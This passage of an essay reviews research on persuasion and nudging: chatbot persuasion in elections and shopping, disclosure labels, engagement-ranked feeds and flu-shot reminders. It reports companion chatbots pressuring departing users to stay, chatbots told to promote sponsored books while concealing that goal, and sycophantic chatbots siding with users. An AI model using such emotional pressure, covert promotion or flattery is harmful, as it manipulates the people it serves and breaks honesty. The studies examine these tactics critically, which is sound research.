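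Shopping seems to be even easier to influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue, and randomly made a fifth of the books "sponsored". With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, the share was only slightly higher, at 26.8%. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, it rose to 61.2%.

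Most of these readers probably didn't care much which book they got, so the strong effect doesn't show that a chatbot could change a strong preference. Elections are a harder test. Lin and colleagues reported in 2025 that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale, and that chatbots moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by about ten. One would expect a smaller effect in the American election because most voters had already heard a great deal about it.

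A system can also steer choices without giving any reasons. In a 2020 laboratory study, Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a neural network to imitate people's behavior in simple decision games. They then trained a second network, the adversary, to exploit the imitation's habits by controlling what happened after each choice, such as when a reward appeared. When the adversary played against real people, it steered many of them toward the choices its designers had targeted. The games were artificial, and the adversary controlled almost everything the players experienced. The study is now mostly of historical interest, but it shows that steering like that of the simulated recommenders described earlier has also been done with human subjects.

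### How long the effect lasts

In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, people who had talked with GPT-4o kept between 36% and 42% of the change a month later. For the contest with the debaters, the researchers went back to 2,782 people in September 2026, about ten months after most of them had had their conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

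A lasting change of two points from one short conversation is still remarkable, but outside a paid study few people will spend 14 minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot. When Velez and colleagues had a chatbot slip its arguments into people's ordinary use over eight weeks, attitudes barely moved. The strength of a single conversation may matter less than how many conversations an operator can start and whether people stay in them. That gives an advantage to companies whose chatbots people already use every day. *AI out-persuades expert humans* raises the possibility that such companies could tilt public debates just by choosing which positions their models will argue for.

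### Defaults that people know about

If the hidden-influence account is right, announcing a nudge should weaken it, at least if it worked by escaping notice.

Loewenstein and colleagues tested whether disclosure weakens a default's influence in 2015, using a hypothetical advance directive, a document in which people set out the medical care they would want if they became too ill to speak for themselves. The form had a default already selected. Some participants learned about the default before filling in the form, and others learned afterwards and could then change their answers. The default still influenced both groups. In 2018, Bruns and colleagues found similarly that a default raised people's contributions to climate protection in a laboratory. Telling participants that the default might influence them, or what it was for, or both, made no significant difference. The review *Emotion Beyond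 Bias* also concludes that people's susceptibility to a nudge doesn't depend on disclosure, but does depend on whether they already wanted the option it favours.

Critics who believed that nudges work only when people are unaware of them were wrong about defaults. If automatic enrolment works just as well when everyone knows about it, an employer can announce it without losing any members of the plan. Announcing it would satisfy Thaler and Sunstein's publicity principle and avoid the charge of hidden influence.

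For the same reason, disclosure is a weak protection against a dishonest employer. If the default put people's savings into a fund with high fees, most of them might stay in it even if the employer disclosed this. An employee who reads the notice, thinks the default is sensible and keeps it has made her own decision, but the notice doesn't help one who stays out of inertia. The finding about what people already wanted is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that a default influences people less when they prefer something else.

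### Labels on what an AI writes

Lawmakers have mostly tried to make AI influence visible by requiring labels. Earlier studies of such labels had mixed results. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which arguments labelled as AI-written persuaded people less than identical arguments labelled as human-written, and others in which a label made little difference.

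In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group was told that an expert AI model had written it, another was told that a human policy expert had, and a third saw no label. Nearly everyone shown the AI label believed it. The messages shifted people's views of the policies by 9.7 points on average, and this effect differed by only about a tenth of a point between the AI-label and no-label groups.

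*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared two kinds of disclosure. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign, using the fact-heavy strategy that had worked best in 2025. One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated. A third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and an order to conceal its goal.

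The AI label did not protect people, who moved 13.1 points with it and 12.6 without it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest this is because at least 98% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI anyway. Seeing the instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points. People who saw them argued back more, thought worse of the campaign's methods and supported heavier penalties for it.

Two other experiments from 2026 had less encouraging results. In one of their book-buying trials, Salvi and colleagues warned people that the chatbot would promote certain books and marked those books "Sponsored", but 55.5% still chose a sponsored book. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss one of their own quarrels with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot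 might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot less and found it less objective than people who saw no banner, but they were about as sure of being in the right and no more willing to make up.

| What people learned | Influence without the disclosure | Influence with it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote the message (Gallegos and colleagues) | About 10 points | No significant change |
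| They were talking to an AI (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 12.6 points | 13.1 points |
| What the chatbot was trying to do, and how (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 12.6 points | 6.3 points |
| Which books had a sponsor (Salvi and colleagues) | 61.2% chose one | 55.5% chose one, not a significant drop |
| The chatbot might flatter them (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Not comparable | No reliable change |

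The last two results don't rule out modest benefits. The drop of nearly six points in the book trial may be real, though the study was too small to confirm it, and Ibrahim and colleagues can't exclude a slight effect on people's sense of being right. Still, neither warning came close to halving the influence.

The most successful disclosure may have worked because it was specific. It told people which position the chatbot would defend and that it had been instructed to hide its purpose, so they knew what to be suspicious of. The banner about flattery only warned that it might happen, and most people find it easier to believe that other users fall for flattery than that they do themselves. The shoppers knew exactly which books were sponsored, but many of them may not have minded. A sponsored book can still be good, and most of those who had chosen to keep their book instead of taking a dollar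 kept it after everything was disclosed. But about 5% of participants in the persuasion groups switched to the dollar, including in the group that had seen the labels from the start.

### What this means for hidden influence

A narrower version of Susser and colleagues' account is consistent with these experiments. Knowing that the speaker is a machine hardly matters, but people do need to know the goal behind the message. Ruth, who got the guilt message about her flu shot, would learn much more from a line saying "We chose this text because people like you respond to guilt" than from one saying "This text was written by AI".

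Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment also comes close to the test proposed earlier for selected facts, which is whether people would decide the same way if they knew what the sender was doing. About half of the shift remained after disclosure. The other half wasn't necessarily all manipulation, because disclosure can also make people reject good arguments. A patient who reads that a clinic's chatbot has instructions to promote vaccination may discount a sound fact about flu. The half that disappeared therefore includes some manipulation and some unfair suspicion, but nobody has measured how much of each.

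Hiding an influence can weaken it. When Salvi and colleagues told their chatbot to conceal that it was promoting certain books, people chose a sponsored book 40.7% of the time, compared with 61.2% when the chatbot promoted them without trying to hide it. Concealment also made the promotion harder to detect. Participants' accuracy in identifying the promoted books, counting those who noticed nothing as zero, fell from 17.9% to 9.5%. An operator who cares only about immediate sales therefore has no reason to hide the promotion, but one who fears regulators or angry customers may accept a weaker effect to avoid detection.

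Disclosure also hurts honest operators. A health agency that published its chatbot's instructions might lose half of its effect and some of its reputation, while a rival that published nothing would keep both. Few operators will therefore reveal their goals voluntarily, and a false statement of purpose could be worse than none. For these reasons, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They also warn that disclosures may lose their effect as people get used to them, as has already happened with cookie notices.

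The experiments on flattery suggest a remedy other than disclosure. If people can know that a chatbot flatters them and still come away more certain that they were right, the most reliable protection is to stop it from flattering them. The same may be true of a feed that keeps a viewer up too late, since she probably knows that it is keeping her up.

### Whether a weak effect excuses the attempt

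Dung argues that nudges are harder to justify if most of them barely work, even though their critics' worries may then seem unfounded. Defenders have to weigh the good that nudges do against any moral objection, such as disrespect for people's reasoning. If a nudge turns out to do less good than expected, the objection may remain nearly as strong.

Suppose the journal studies led a health agency to expect 87 extra shots for every thousand guilt messages it sent, and it got 14. The agency would still have to justify trying to make a thousand people feel guilty, but with less than a sixth of the benefit it expected.

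Dung accepts that a weaker influence is a smaller threat to autonomy for some objections to nudges, but not for others. If the objection is that citizens can't see the nudge or that it misleads them, the nudge is about as objectionable when it fails as when it succeeds. If the objection is that it bypasses people's reasoning, part of the wrong lies in trying and part in succeeding. It seems hard to believe that the wrong shrinks in exact proportion to the effect, because a nudge ten times as effective would then be ten times as bad.

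Benn and Lazar, by contrast, argue that an attempt at stochastic manipulation shows its target less disrespect if it will probably fail. This is compatible with Dung's position, which allows that an attempt less likely to succeed can be a smaller wrong and requires only that the wrong not shrink in proportion to the chance of success.

Dung's argument is strong against guilt trips and misleading messages but weak against plain reminders, which are hardly morally objectionable, so even a tiny benefit can justify them. He also sets aside cases in which a nudge fails mainly with people it would have made worse off. Those cases may be common if people respond mostly to nudges toward things they already wanted. A reminder that moves only Luke, who keeps forgetting his pills, has a weak average effect, but it is better because it leaves everybody else alone.

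Having only a weak influence is even less of an excuse when a small shift decides something for everyone, as in a close election. Nobody has shown that a chatbot can swing an election, and the International AI Safety Report found that AI manipulation outside the laboratory was documented but not widespread. But the influence seems to be limited by how many people an operator can reach and keep in conversation, and that can change quickly.

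An operator rarely knows beforehand that an influence will be weak. The forecasters DellaVigna and Linos consulted typically expected the government nudges to raise take-up by 4 percentage points, nearly three times the actual increase. Someone who relies on such a forecast when sending a manipulative message intends to move far more people than the message does, and deserves no credit because the forecast was wrong.

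## Whether recommender systems give people what they want

A company that runs a feed can defend it by pointing to how much people use it. Nobody forces them to open the app, and someone who watches three sailing films in a row presumably wanted to. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference, and one that people report a stated preference. Critics reply that people often do things they would rather not do, especially late at night, and that a system trained on their behaviour will learn to exploit these lapses. Researchers have tested both claims on real users, mostly on social media.

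### How an engagement ranker scores a post

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including whether the user would retweet it, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. A ranker of this kind multiplies each predicted probability by a weight that reflects how much the operator values that action, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top.

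Suppose the weights are 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and 10 for lingering. These weights and the probabilities below are invented.

| Post | Like | Reply | Linger | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cousin's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.50 |
| An article about sailing | 10% | 2% | 5% | 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.80 |
| An insult to the party the user votes for | 4% | 5% | 6% | 0.04 + 0.50 + 0.60 = 1.14 |

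The insult comes first. If every weight were 1, the scores would be 0.23 for the photo, 0.17 for the article and 0.15 for the insult, and the order would be reversed. The predictions about the user are the same in both cases, so the order depends on the operator's decision about which actions show that she wants something, and a furious reply counts as much as a grateful one.

### What people say about the posts they get

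Milli and colleagues compared this kind of ranking with what people said they wanted to see. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants saw all of these in random order and said for each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

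Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets were much angrier, and its selection as a whole left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so the extra use came with only slightly more satisfaction overall and less satisfaction with political tweets.

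An operator could object that people give survey answers that sound respectable. Someone who says she doesn't want to see political quarrels may indeed enjoy them, but the operator needs evidence of that other than her lingering, since people also linger on things that upset them. The small overall preference for the algorithm's choices is better evidence for the operator, because it suggests that the feed as a whole wasn't working against people's wishes.

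The researchers also simulated a feed based on stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of roughly 20. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed. Partisanship fell mainly because the simulated feed left out tweets from the other side, and hostility fell mainly because it left out attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed became much less hostile and favoured the reader's own side much less. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them, so it can't show what a platform could do with all the tweets available to it.

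### Use that people try to limit

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, looked for evidence of self-control problems in people's behaviour. In a randomised experiment, they temporarily paid some participants to use social media less. These participants still used it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly habit. When participants could limit their own future screen time, their use fell substantially. This suggests self-control problems, because someone who always stuck to her plans would have little reason to set a limit.

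Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. On that estimate, a person who spends 100 minutes a day on these apps would spend 69 if she had no self-control problems. The figure depends on the model's assumptions about how habits form, but the limits that people set for themselves are hard to dismiss as evidence of self-control problems.

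A viewer who sets a time limit and later overrides it is an especially hard case for a company that relies on revealed preference, because setting the limit and overriding it are both choices. She has revealed two preferences, and a count of minutes watched records only the second. If the company said the later choice was her real preference, it would have to explain why a choice she made when she was tired, with the next video already playing, is better evidence than one she made with time to think.

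By the same estimate, people apparently don't regret the other 69% of their use in this way, so the critics' case applies to a large minority of the time people spend. In a 2026 policy brief, Allcott and colleagues recommend that policymakers consider ways to help users act on their own long-run preferences. This is close to Thaler and Sunstein's standard of making people better off "as judged by themselves". The European Union's findings on TikTok also concern design that makes it hard to stop.

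### When a user says goodbye

A user who says goodbye to a chatbot is saying that they want to end the conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens after users say goodbye on companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, confidants or romantic partners. In three sets of real chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, and more often in longer ones.

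The researchers then had a language model play the user on six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four messages with a companion and then announced that it was leaving. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The most common kind complained that the user was leaving too soon. Others suggested that the chatbot would suffer, or described it holding the user back by the arm. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no such replies, so companion apps can evidently work without them. The audit can't establish why the other five produced them. The companies may have asked for them, training on engagement may have favoured them, or the chatbots may have been imitating clingy characters from fiction.

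De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and send a farewell, after which they could leave or stay. If the chatbot simply said goodbye, people stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. If it said it had one more thing to tell them before they went, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Needy or controlling replies had smaller effects. Participants' ratings of their feelings suggested that curiosity and anger kept them in the conversation and that enjoyment explained none of the increase. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving.

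The participants were following instructions when they said goodbye, so they may not have wanted to leave, and staying an extra minute or so is a small loss. Still, a system rewarded for messages sent would have scored the "one more thing" reply more than ten times as high as a polite goodbye, though people expected no more enjoyment from staying.

Annoyed customers may not correct this either. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and said how they would react. Needy and controlling replies made them more inclined to quit the app and to complain about it to others. The "one more thing" reply, which had kept people longest, had neither effect, so a company that watched for complaints would drop the needy and controlling replies but keep this one.

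### Platforms that users would rather do without

Even when a person fully intends to use a platform, her use may be a poor guide to whether it makes her better off. The standard way to value a product is to find out how much money people would require to give it up while everyone else keeps it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on TikTok and Instagram in which college students made choices with real consequences. By this standard measure, both platforms benefited their users.

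But a student who leaves alone misses the jokes and the invitations. Part of the payment she would want for leaving is therefore compensation for being left out, which harms her only because everyone else is on the platform. When Bursztyn and colleagues accounted for this harm, the estimated benefit became negative. They call the situation a product market trap, in which active users of a platform would prefer it not to exist.

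Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student rates her life at 100 if nobody has the app, at 90 if everybody has it, and at 40 if everybody has it except her. Quitting alone would lose her 50 points, so she uses the app every day and would want a lot of money to stop. Yet she would gain 10 points if everyone quit together. Her behaviour is sensible, but it doesn't show that the app improves her life.

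College students may feel exclusion more than most people do. They were also making choices about whole platforms, so the result doesn't show that ranking algorithms are to blame. Instagram might be a trap even if it showed posts in chronological order. But an algorithm that keeps one student on the app longer makes staying away worse for her friends, and no user's engagement score includes that harm.

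### Turning the algorithm off, and turning it on

People's choices are weaker evidence of what they wanted if the recommender system helped produce those choices. The best field experiments on this question come from politics.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report an experiment they ran with Meta during the 2020 American election. They moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feeds to chronological ones. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. One interpretation is that the algorithms had little influence on what people thought.

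*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that conclusion. In summer 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one increased engagement and made their views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, those who switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Switching the other way changed none of these views.

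The difference seems to come from the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and less than half as many from news organisations. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. Those who switched away kept following the same accounts, so their chronological feeds still reflected the algorithm's earlier recommendations. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off, like the one in 2020, would miss such an effect. However, the two groups on X had chosen different feeds to begin with and may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

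These people were more likely to follow activists than similar users who stayed on the chronological feed. They chose to follow those accounts, so in one sense X could say that they had asked for them, but the feed appears to have influenced that choice. Milli and colleagues' comparison has the same limitation, which they acknowledge, because the algorithm had probably influenced whom their participants followed. Some people may well be glad of the accounts they found this way, but the extra engagement on X came with no detectable change in how satisfied people were with their lives.

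### Ranking posts to reduce hostility

Other researchers have tried to build better feeds, many of them to reduce affective polarisation, which is dislike of people who support the other party. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of consenting users, 1,256 of whom completed the study. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility toward the other party and support for political violence.

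After a week with flagged posts pushed down the feed, people felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people with an unaltered feed. In a parallel experiment, people who saw more of these posts felt 2.5 degrees colder. In surveys inside the feed, people also reported less anger and sadness when they saw fewer hostile posts, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey. In this early version of the paper, the researchers found no significant change in how much people used X. According to ScienceBlog's report on the published version, people who were shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on the platform and liked fewer posts, but engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw.

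In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test with 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers. Their browser extension applied one of five alternative rankers for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some rankers used bridging, which favours posts that people on both sides of a divide are likely to value or that show qualities such as curiosity and compassion. Another added news from reliable outlets.

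On average, the rankers narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other by 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, points out that engagement fell on two of the three platforms, despite the promise in the paper's subtitle of less polarisation "without sacrificing engagement". Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the ranker that added news and one that replaced political posts with posts that challenged stereotypes about each party.

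Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders write their own ranking algorithms. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 Bluesky users. Compared with a chronological feed, an engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the 2024 election and nearly 80% after it. A third feed, which gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly, reduced the outrage. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did.

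| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off | Up to three months | No detectable change in attitudes |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off | Seven weeks | No detectable change in attitudes |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on | Seven weeks | More conservative views on issues, no change in polarisation |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts | One week | Warmer toward the other party |
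| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankers | Up to six months | Slightly less polarised |
| Northwestern University | Engagement feed instead of a chronological one | Eight weeks | Saw their network as more hostile, but posted and shared as before |

Several differences between the experiments help to explain these results. A chronological feed changes the whole mix of posts, so a drop in insults may come with a rise in unreliable news, whereas Piccardi and colleagues changed only one kind of post. The experiments measured different outcomes. Most people decided long ago which party they dislike, but they may still be making up their minds about a recent war or a criminal investigation. A one-week study can also pick up reactions that later fade.

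None of the experiments could measure what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for everybody. Politicians and other frequent posters would probably change what they wrote, which might make the effects larger than any of these figures.

### Steering people toward tolerance

A feed that reduces hostility steers people too, toward a goal that researchers chose. About three-quarters of Piccardi and colleagues' participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X. Anyone who objects to a feed that makes people angrier without their noticing has to explain why it is acceptable to make them more tolerant in the same way.

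The benefit to users isn't enough to justify making them more tolerant, because Stray and colleagues' participants had a slightly worse time and most of the benefit of a less divided country goes to other people. Warmth toward the other party also isn't always the right response. If a party's leaders excuse an attack on a polling station, a voter has good reason to like the party less, and a feed that kept her feelings warm would be hiding that reason from her. The list of attitudes that counted against a post in Piccardi and colleagues' study included opposition to bipartisan cooperation, which a reasonable person can hold. The extension moved a post only if it showed four of the eight attitudes, which protects most ordinary disagreement, but someone still had to decide which attitudes to list. Stray and colleagues say they don't want to eliminate conflict, only to make it constructive.

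Whether a ranker's influence is legitimate depends a lot on what it scores. The rankers in these experiments scored posts on their content, such as whether they contained insults or careful reasoning, and users can read and dispute those criteria. A platform could instead train its algorithm directly on users' warmth toward the opposing party. That would reward the system for influencing users in any way that worked, including by hiding true but damaging news about that party.

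The participants in Piccardi and colleagues' study had also agreed to take part. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, they knew that their feeds would change but not whether they would see more or fewer hostile posts. A platform that introduced such a ranker for all its users would not have comparable consent. It could get some consent by making the ranker optional and describing it plainly, though the angriest users would probably be the least likely to choose it.

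Critics who want platforms to leave people alone also face a difficulty, because keeping the current ranking means keeping weights chosen to raise engagement. Even the chronological feed in 2020 showed people more untrustworthy content.

### What other rankings would settle

People's behaviour is reasonably good evidence of what they want when they can stop easily and won't miss out if their friends carry on. Much ordinary viewing probably meets both conditions. Behaviour is much worse evidence in cases of political anger, late-night viewing, conversations the user has tried to end, and platforms that everyone uses because everyone else does. An operator can gauge the problem by asking a sample of users the next morning whether they were glad of the time they spent, and comparing their answers with the minutes it recorded.

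It can also build such answers into the ranking. Suppose the operator in the first example adds a prediction of whether the user would say she wants posts like this one, from −1 for a certain no to 1 for a certain yes. The photo gets 0.4, the article 0.5 and the insult −0.3. With a weight of 1 on this prediction, the totals are 0.90, 1.30 and 0.84, and the insult drops from first place to last. With a weight of 0.1, the insult still comes first, with 1.11. A company that uses a small weight can therefore truthfully say that it ranks by what users tell it they want, while hardly changing the feed. Milli and colleagues add that platforms seldom observe stated preferences, so a model would have to predict most of the answers from a small number of surveys.

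Ranking posts by users' stated preferences, if those preferences were given enough weight, would deal with posts that hold people's attention against their wishes. But the operator still wouldn't know when to stop recommending more. A viewer might want to see each of ten sailing films but not want to be awake for the last six, so the system would also need to ask about the evening as a whole or respect the limit she set. This kind of ranking also wouldn't free students from a platform they all wish would disappear, because each of them, asked about a single post, could truthfully say they wanted to see it.

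Bridging-based ranking addresses a different problem, which is that people's own wishes tend to favour their own side. The experiments suggest that it can reduce hostility a little with a small drop in use, and on X with no drop. But it does this by showing some users posts they would not have picked, to improve how they treat other people, so a platform can't justify it by saying that it gives each user what she wants.

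## Whether a good purpose justifies steering in public health

If a good purpose can justify steering at all, it should do so in public health, because almost everyone agrees that flu is worth preventing, whereas people disagree about how warmly they should feel toward a rival party. But health programmes serve two different purposes. Some protect other people as well as the person who takes part, as flu vaccination does, and others protect only that person, for example by encouraging them to skip dessert.

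### Protecting others and protecting people from themselves

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may force adults to act against their will only to prevent harm to others. Their own good doesn't justify force, though anyone may reason or plead with them. Under this harm principle, a government may quarantine someone with a dangerous infection, but it may not ban an adult from eating cake.

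The harm principle limits compulsion, so it is unclear what it implies for a text message. In *Nudging for others' sake*, Van den Hoven (2020) considers hospitals that nudge their staff to get flu shots. On average, fewer than 30% of health professionals in European countries get one. Some ethicists hold that encouraging vaccination doesn't need to be justified by the harm principle, because people can easily say no. That seems right for a plain reminder. Benefits to others become important when an operator wants to apply more pressure or influence people who have already decided against the shot.

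Suppose one nurse wants to protect her patients but keeps forgetting her flu shot. A reminder makes her better off "as judged by herself", as Thaler and Sunstein require. A second nurse has thought about the shot and isn't convinced she should get it. Van den Hoven argues that this standard can't justify nudging her, since the nudge would put the patients' interests ahead of her own aims. A general duty to do good isn't enough to justify the nudge either, because masks and staying home when ill also protect patients, and an injection intrudes on the nurse's body. The same objections apply to a duty to prevent harm, and outbreaks can happen even when enough staff have had the shot. Van den Hoven's tentative answer is solidarity, a shared willingness to bear burdens for others, combined with a professional's responsibility for frail patients. Ruth, the 68-year-old who got the guilt message,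 has no such responsibility, so this argument supports less pressure on her than on the nurse.

If steering benefits only the person being steered, the operator has to know what is good for that person. Wilkinson (2025), in *The Ethics of Public Health Paternalism*, argues that the best case for many policies on alcohol and diet is paternalistic, because they do little for anyone else, and that this case often fails. Advocates tend to assume that healthier people are better off. In the University of Auckland's *Do public health measures really make us happier?* (2025), Wilkinson says they would have to consider how much health matters in people's lives, how an unhealthy choice might be a mistake, and what evidence there is that it is one. He thinks advocates have met this standard only for smoking. He concludes that nobody has yet justified the other policies, though he doesn't conclude that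 they are unjustifiable.

Requiring this much evidence is arguably too strict for a reminder to eat vegetables, which does little damage if it turns out to be misguided, but it is reasonable for taxes and bans. Kenner and Story (2026) note in their review of *The Ethics of Public Health Paternalism* that Wilkinson is most critical of measures that add costs to unhealthy options or remove them. His point about evidence still applies to algorithms, since a system rewarded for weight loss counts every lost kilo as a benefit, even when the person would have preferred to keep the weight and enjoy their food.

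### What vaccination reminders achieve

In autumn 2020, while the Walmart trial was under way, a second megastudy tested 19 text messages on 47,306 patients who had appointments at two American health systems. Among patients who got no message about the vaccine, 42% had a flu shot at their appointment or in the three days before it. The messages raised this rate by an average of 2.1 percentage points. The most effective one said that a flu vaccine "has been reserved for your appointment". BCFG's *A Field-Tested Messaging Technique to Boost Vaccine Uptake* (2021), a summary by the research group behind both trials, advises clinics to say that a vaccine is "reserved" or "waiting for you". It explains that a reserved vaccine feels like the patient's own, so giving it up feels like a loss.

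The evidence for the wording was weaker than this advice suggests. The most successful message raised vaccination by 4.6 points, but the researchers estimated its true effect at about 2.8 points, because the best of 19 results was probably partly due to luck. The data were also consistent with all 19 messages working equally well.

Buttenheim, Milkman and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of the wording itself in *Effects of Ownership Text Message Wording and Reminders*. Some patients read that a flu shot "has been reserved for you" and saw a photograph of a vial labelled "your flu dose". Others read that flu shots would be available and saw the same vial without the label. The vaccination rate was 34.6% in the first group and 33.2% in the second, compared with 31.3% among patients who got neither message. The 1.4-point difference between the two wordings could easily have been due to chance,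 even with more than 3,300 patients in each group.

Larger trials with COVID-19 vaccines give the wording more support. Dai, Saccardo and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, studied 93,354 patients of UCLA Health, a Californian health system. A text reminder with a booking link raised vaccinations within the health system by 3.6 percentage points in four weeks, from 13.9%. The gain was 2.1 points when vaccinations elsewhere were included, so presumably the reminder only changed where some patients got vaccinated. Telling patients to "claim your dose" added 1.1 points to the effect of a reminder within the health system. A two-minute video correcting misconceptions had no detectable additional effect. Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations*, found that reminders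 and "claim your dose" also worked for boosters. Messages that addressed misconceptions did no better than simple reminders, although they had raised people's stated intentions in an online experiment.

Some nudges mainly get people to do sooner what they would have done anyway. In *Effect of Text Message Reminders and Vaccine Reservations on Adherence*, Patel, Fogel and colleagues (2022) texted a reserved vaccination date to health workers whose employer had a COVID-19 vaccination policy. After two weeks, the share complying with the policy was 4.9 percentage points higher than in the control group. By the fourth week, close to the policy's deadline, the difference was no longer significant.

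In late 2021, Austrian authorities mailed unvaccinated adults letters with a pre-booked vaccination appointment, which they could ignore without penalty. Moeller, Halla and Thomas (2026), in *Pre-Booked Vaccination Appointments as a Nudge*, estimate that the letters raised vaccination on the appointed day by 0.8 percentage points, with no sign that people were just getting vaccinated sooner than they otherwise would have. The effect was larger among disadvantaged people and much weaker in places where an anti-vaccination party had done well in elections.

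These results suggest that reminders mostly help people who are already fairly willing. In the first COVID-19 trial, too, the reminder worked better on patients who had recently had a flu shot. Many of the people who respond to reminders are probably like Luke, who forgets his pills. But an agency under pressure to reach the unwilling will be tempted to try something stronger.

### Whether "reserved for you" misleads

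The Austrian letters also said that a vaccination "was reserved for you", and they gave a place and a date. The word "reserved" is more doubtful in an American clinic with enough vaccine for everybody. A patient who declines a "reserved" dose there can still get one next week, so the feeling of loss is mistaken. It does little harm, but the message works partly by creating that feeling.

*When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* (Kiener, 2021) offers a useful test for medical treatment. A nudge undermines a patient's consent if, and only if, the person using it can't justify it to the patient. If a clinic tells a patient that a dose is reserved for her and has set doses aside, it could explain, "We kept one for you so that you wouldn't have a wasted trip," but a clinic that hasn't would have to say, "We called it reserved because you would dislike losing it." The second clinic could start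 setting doses aside, or it could write "available" instead, which might lower uptake by a point or so. "Claim your dose" is easier to defend, because the UCLA patients were entitled to one.

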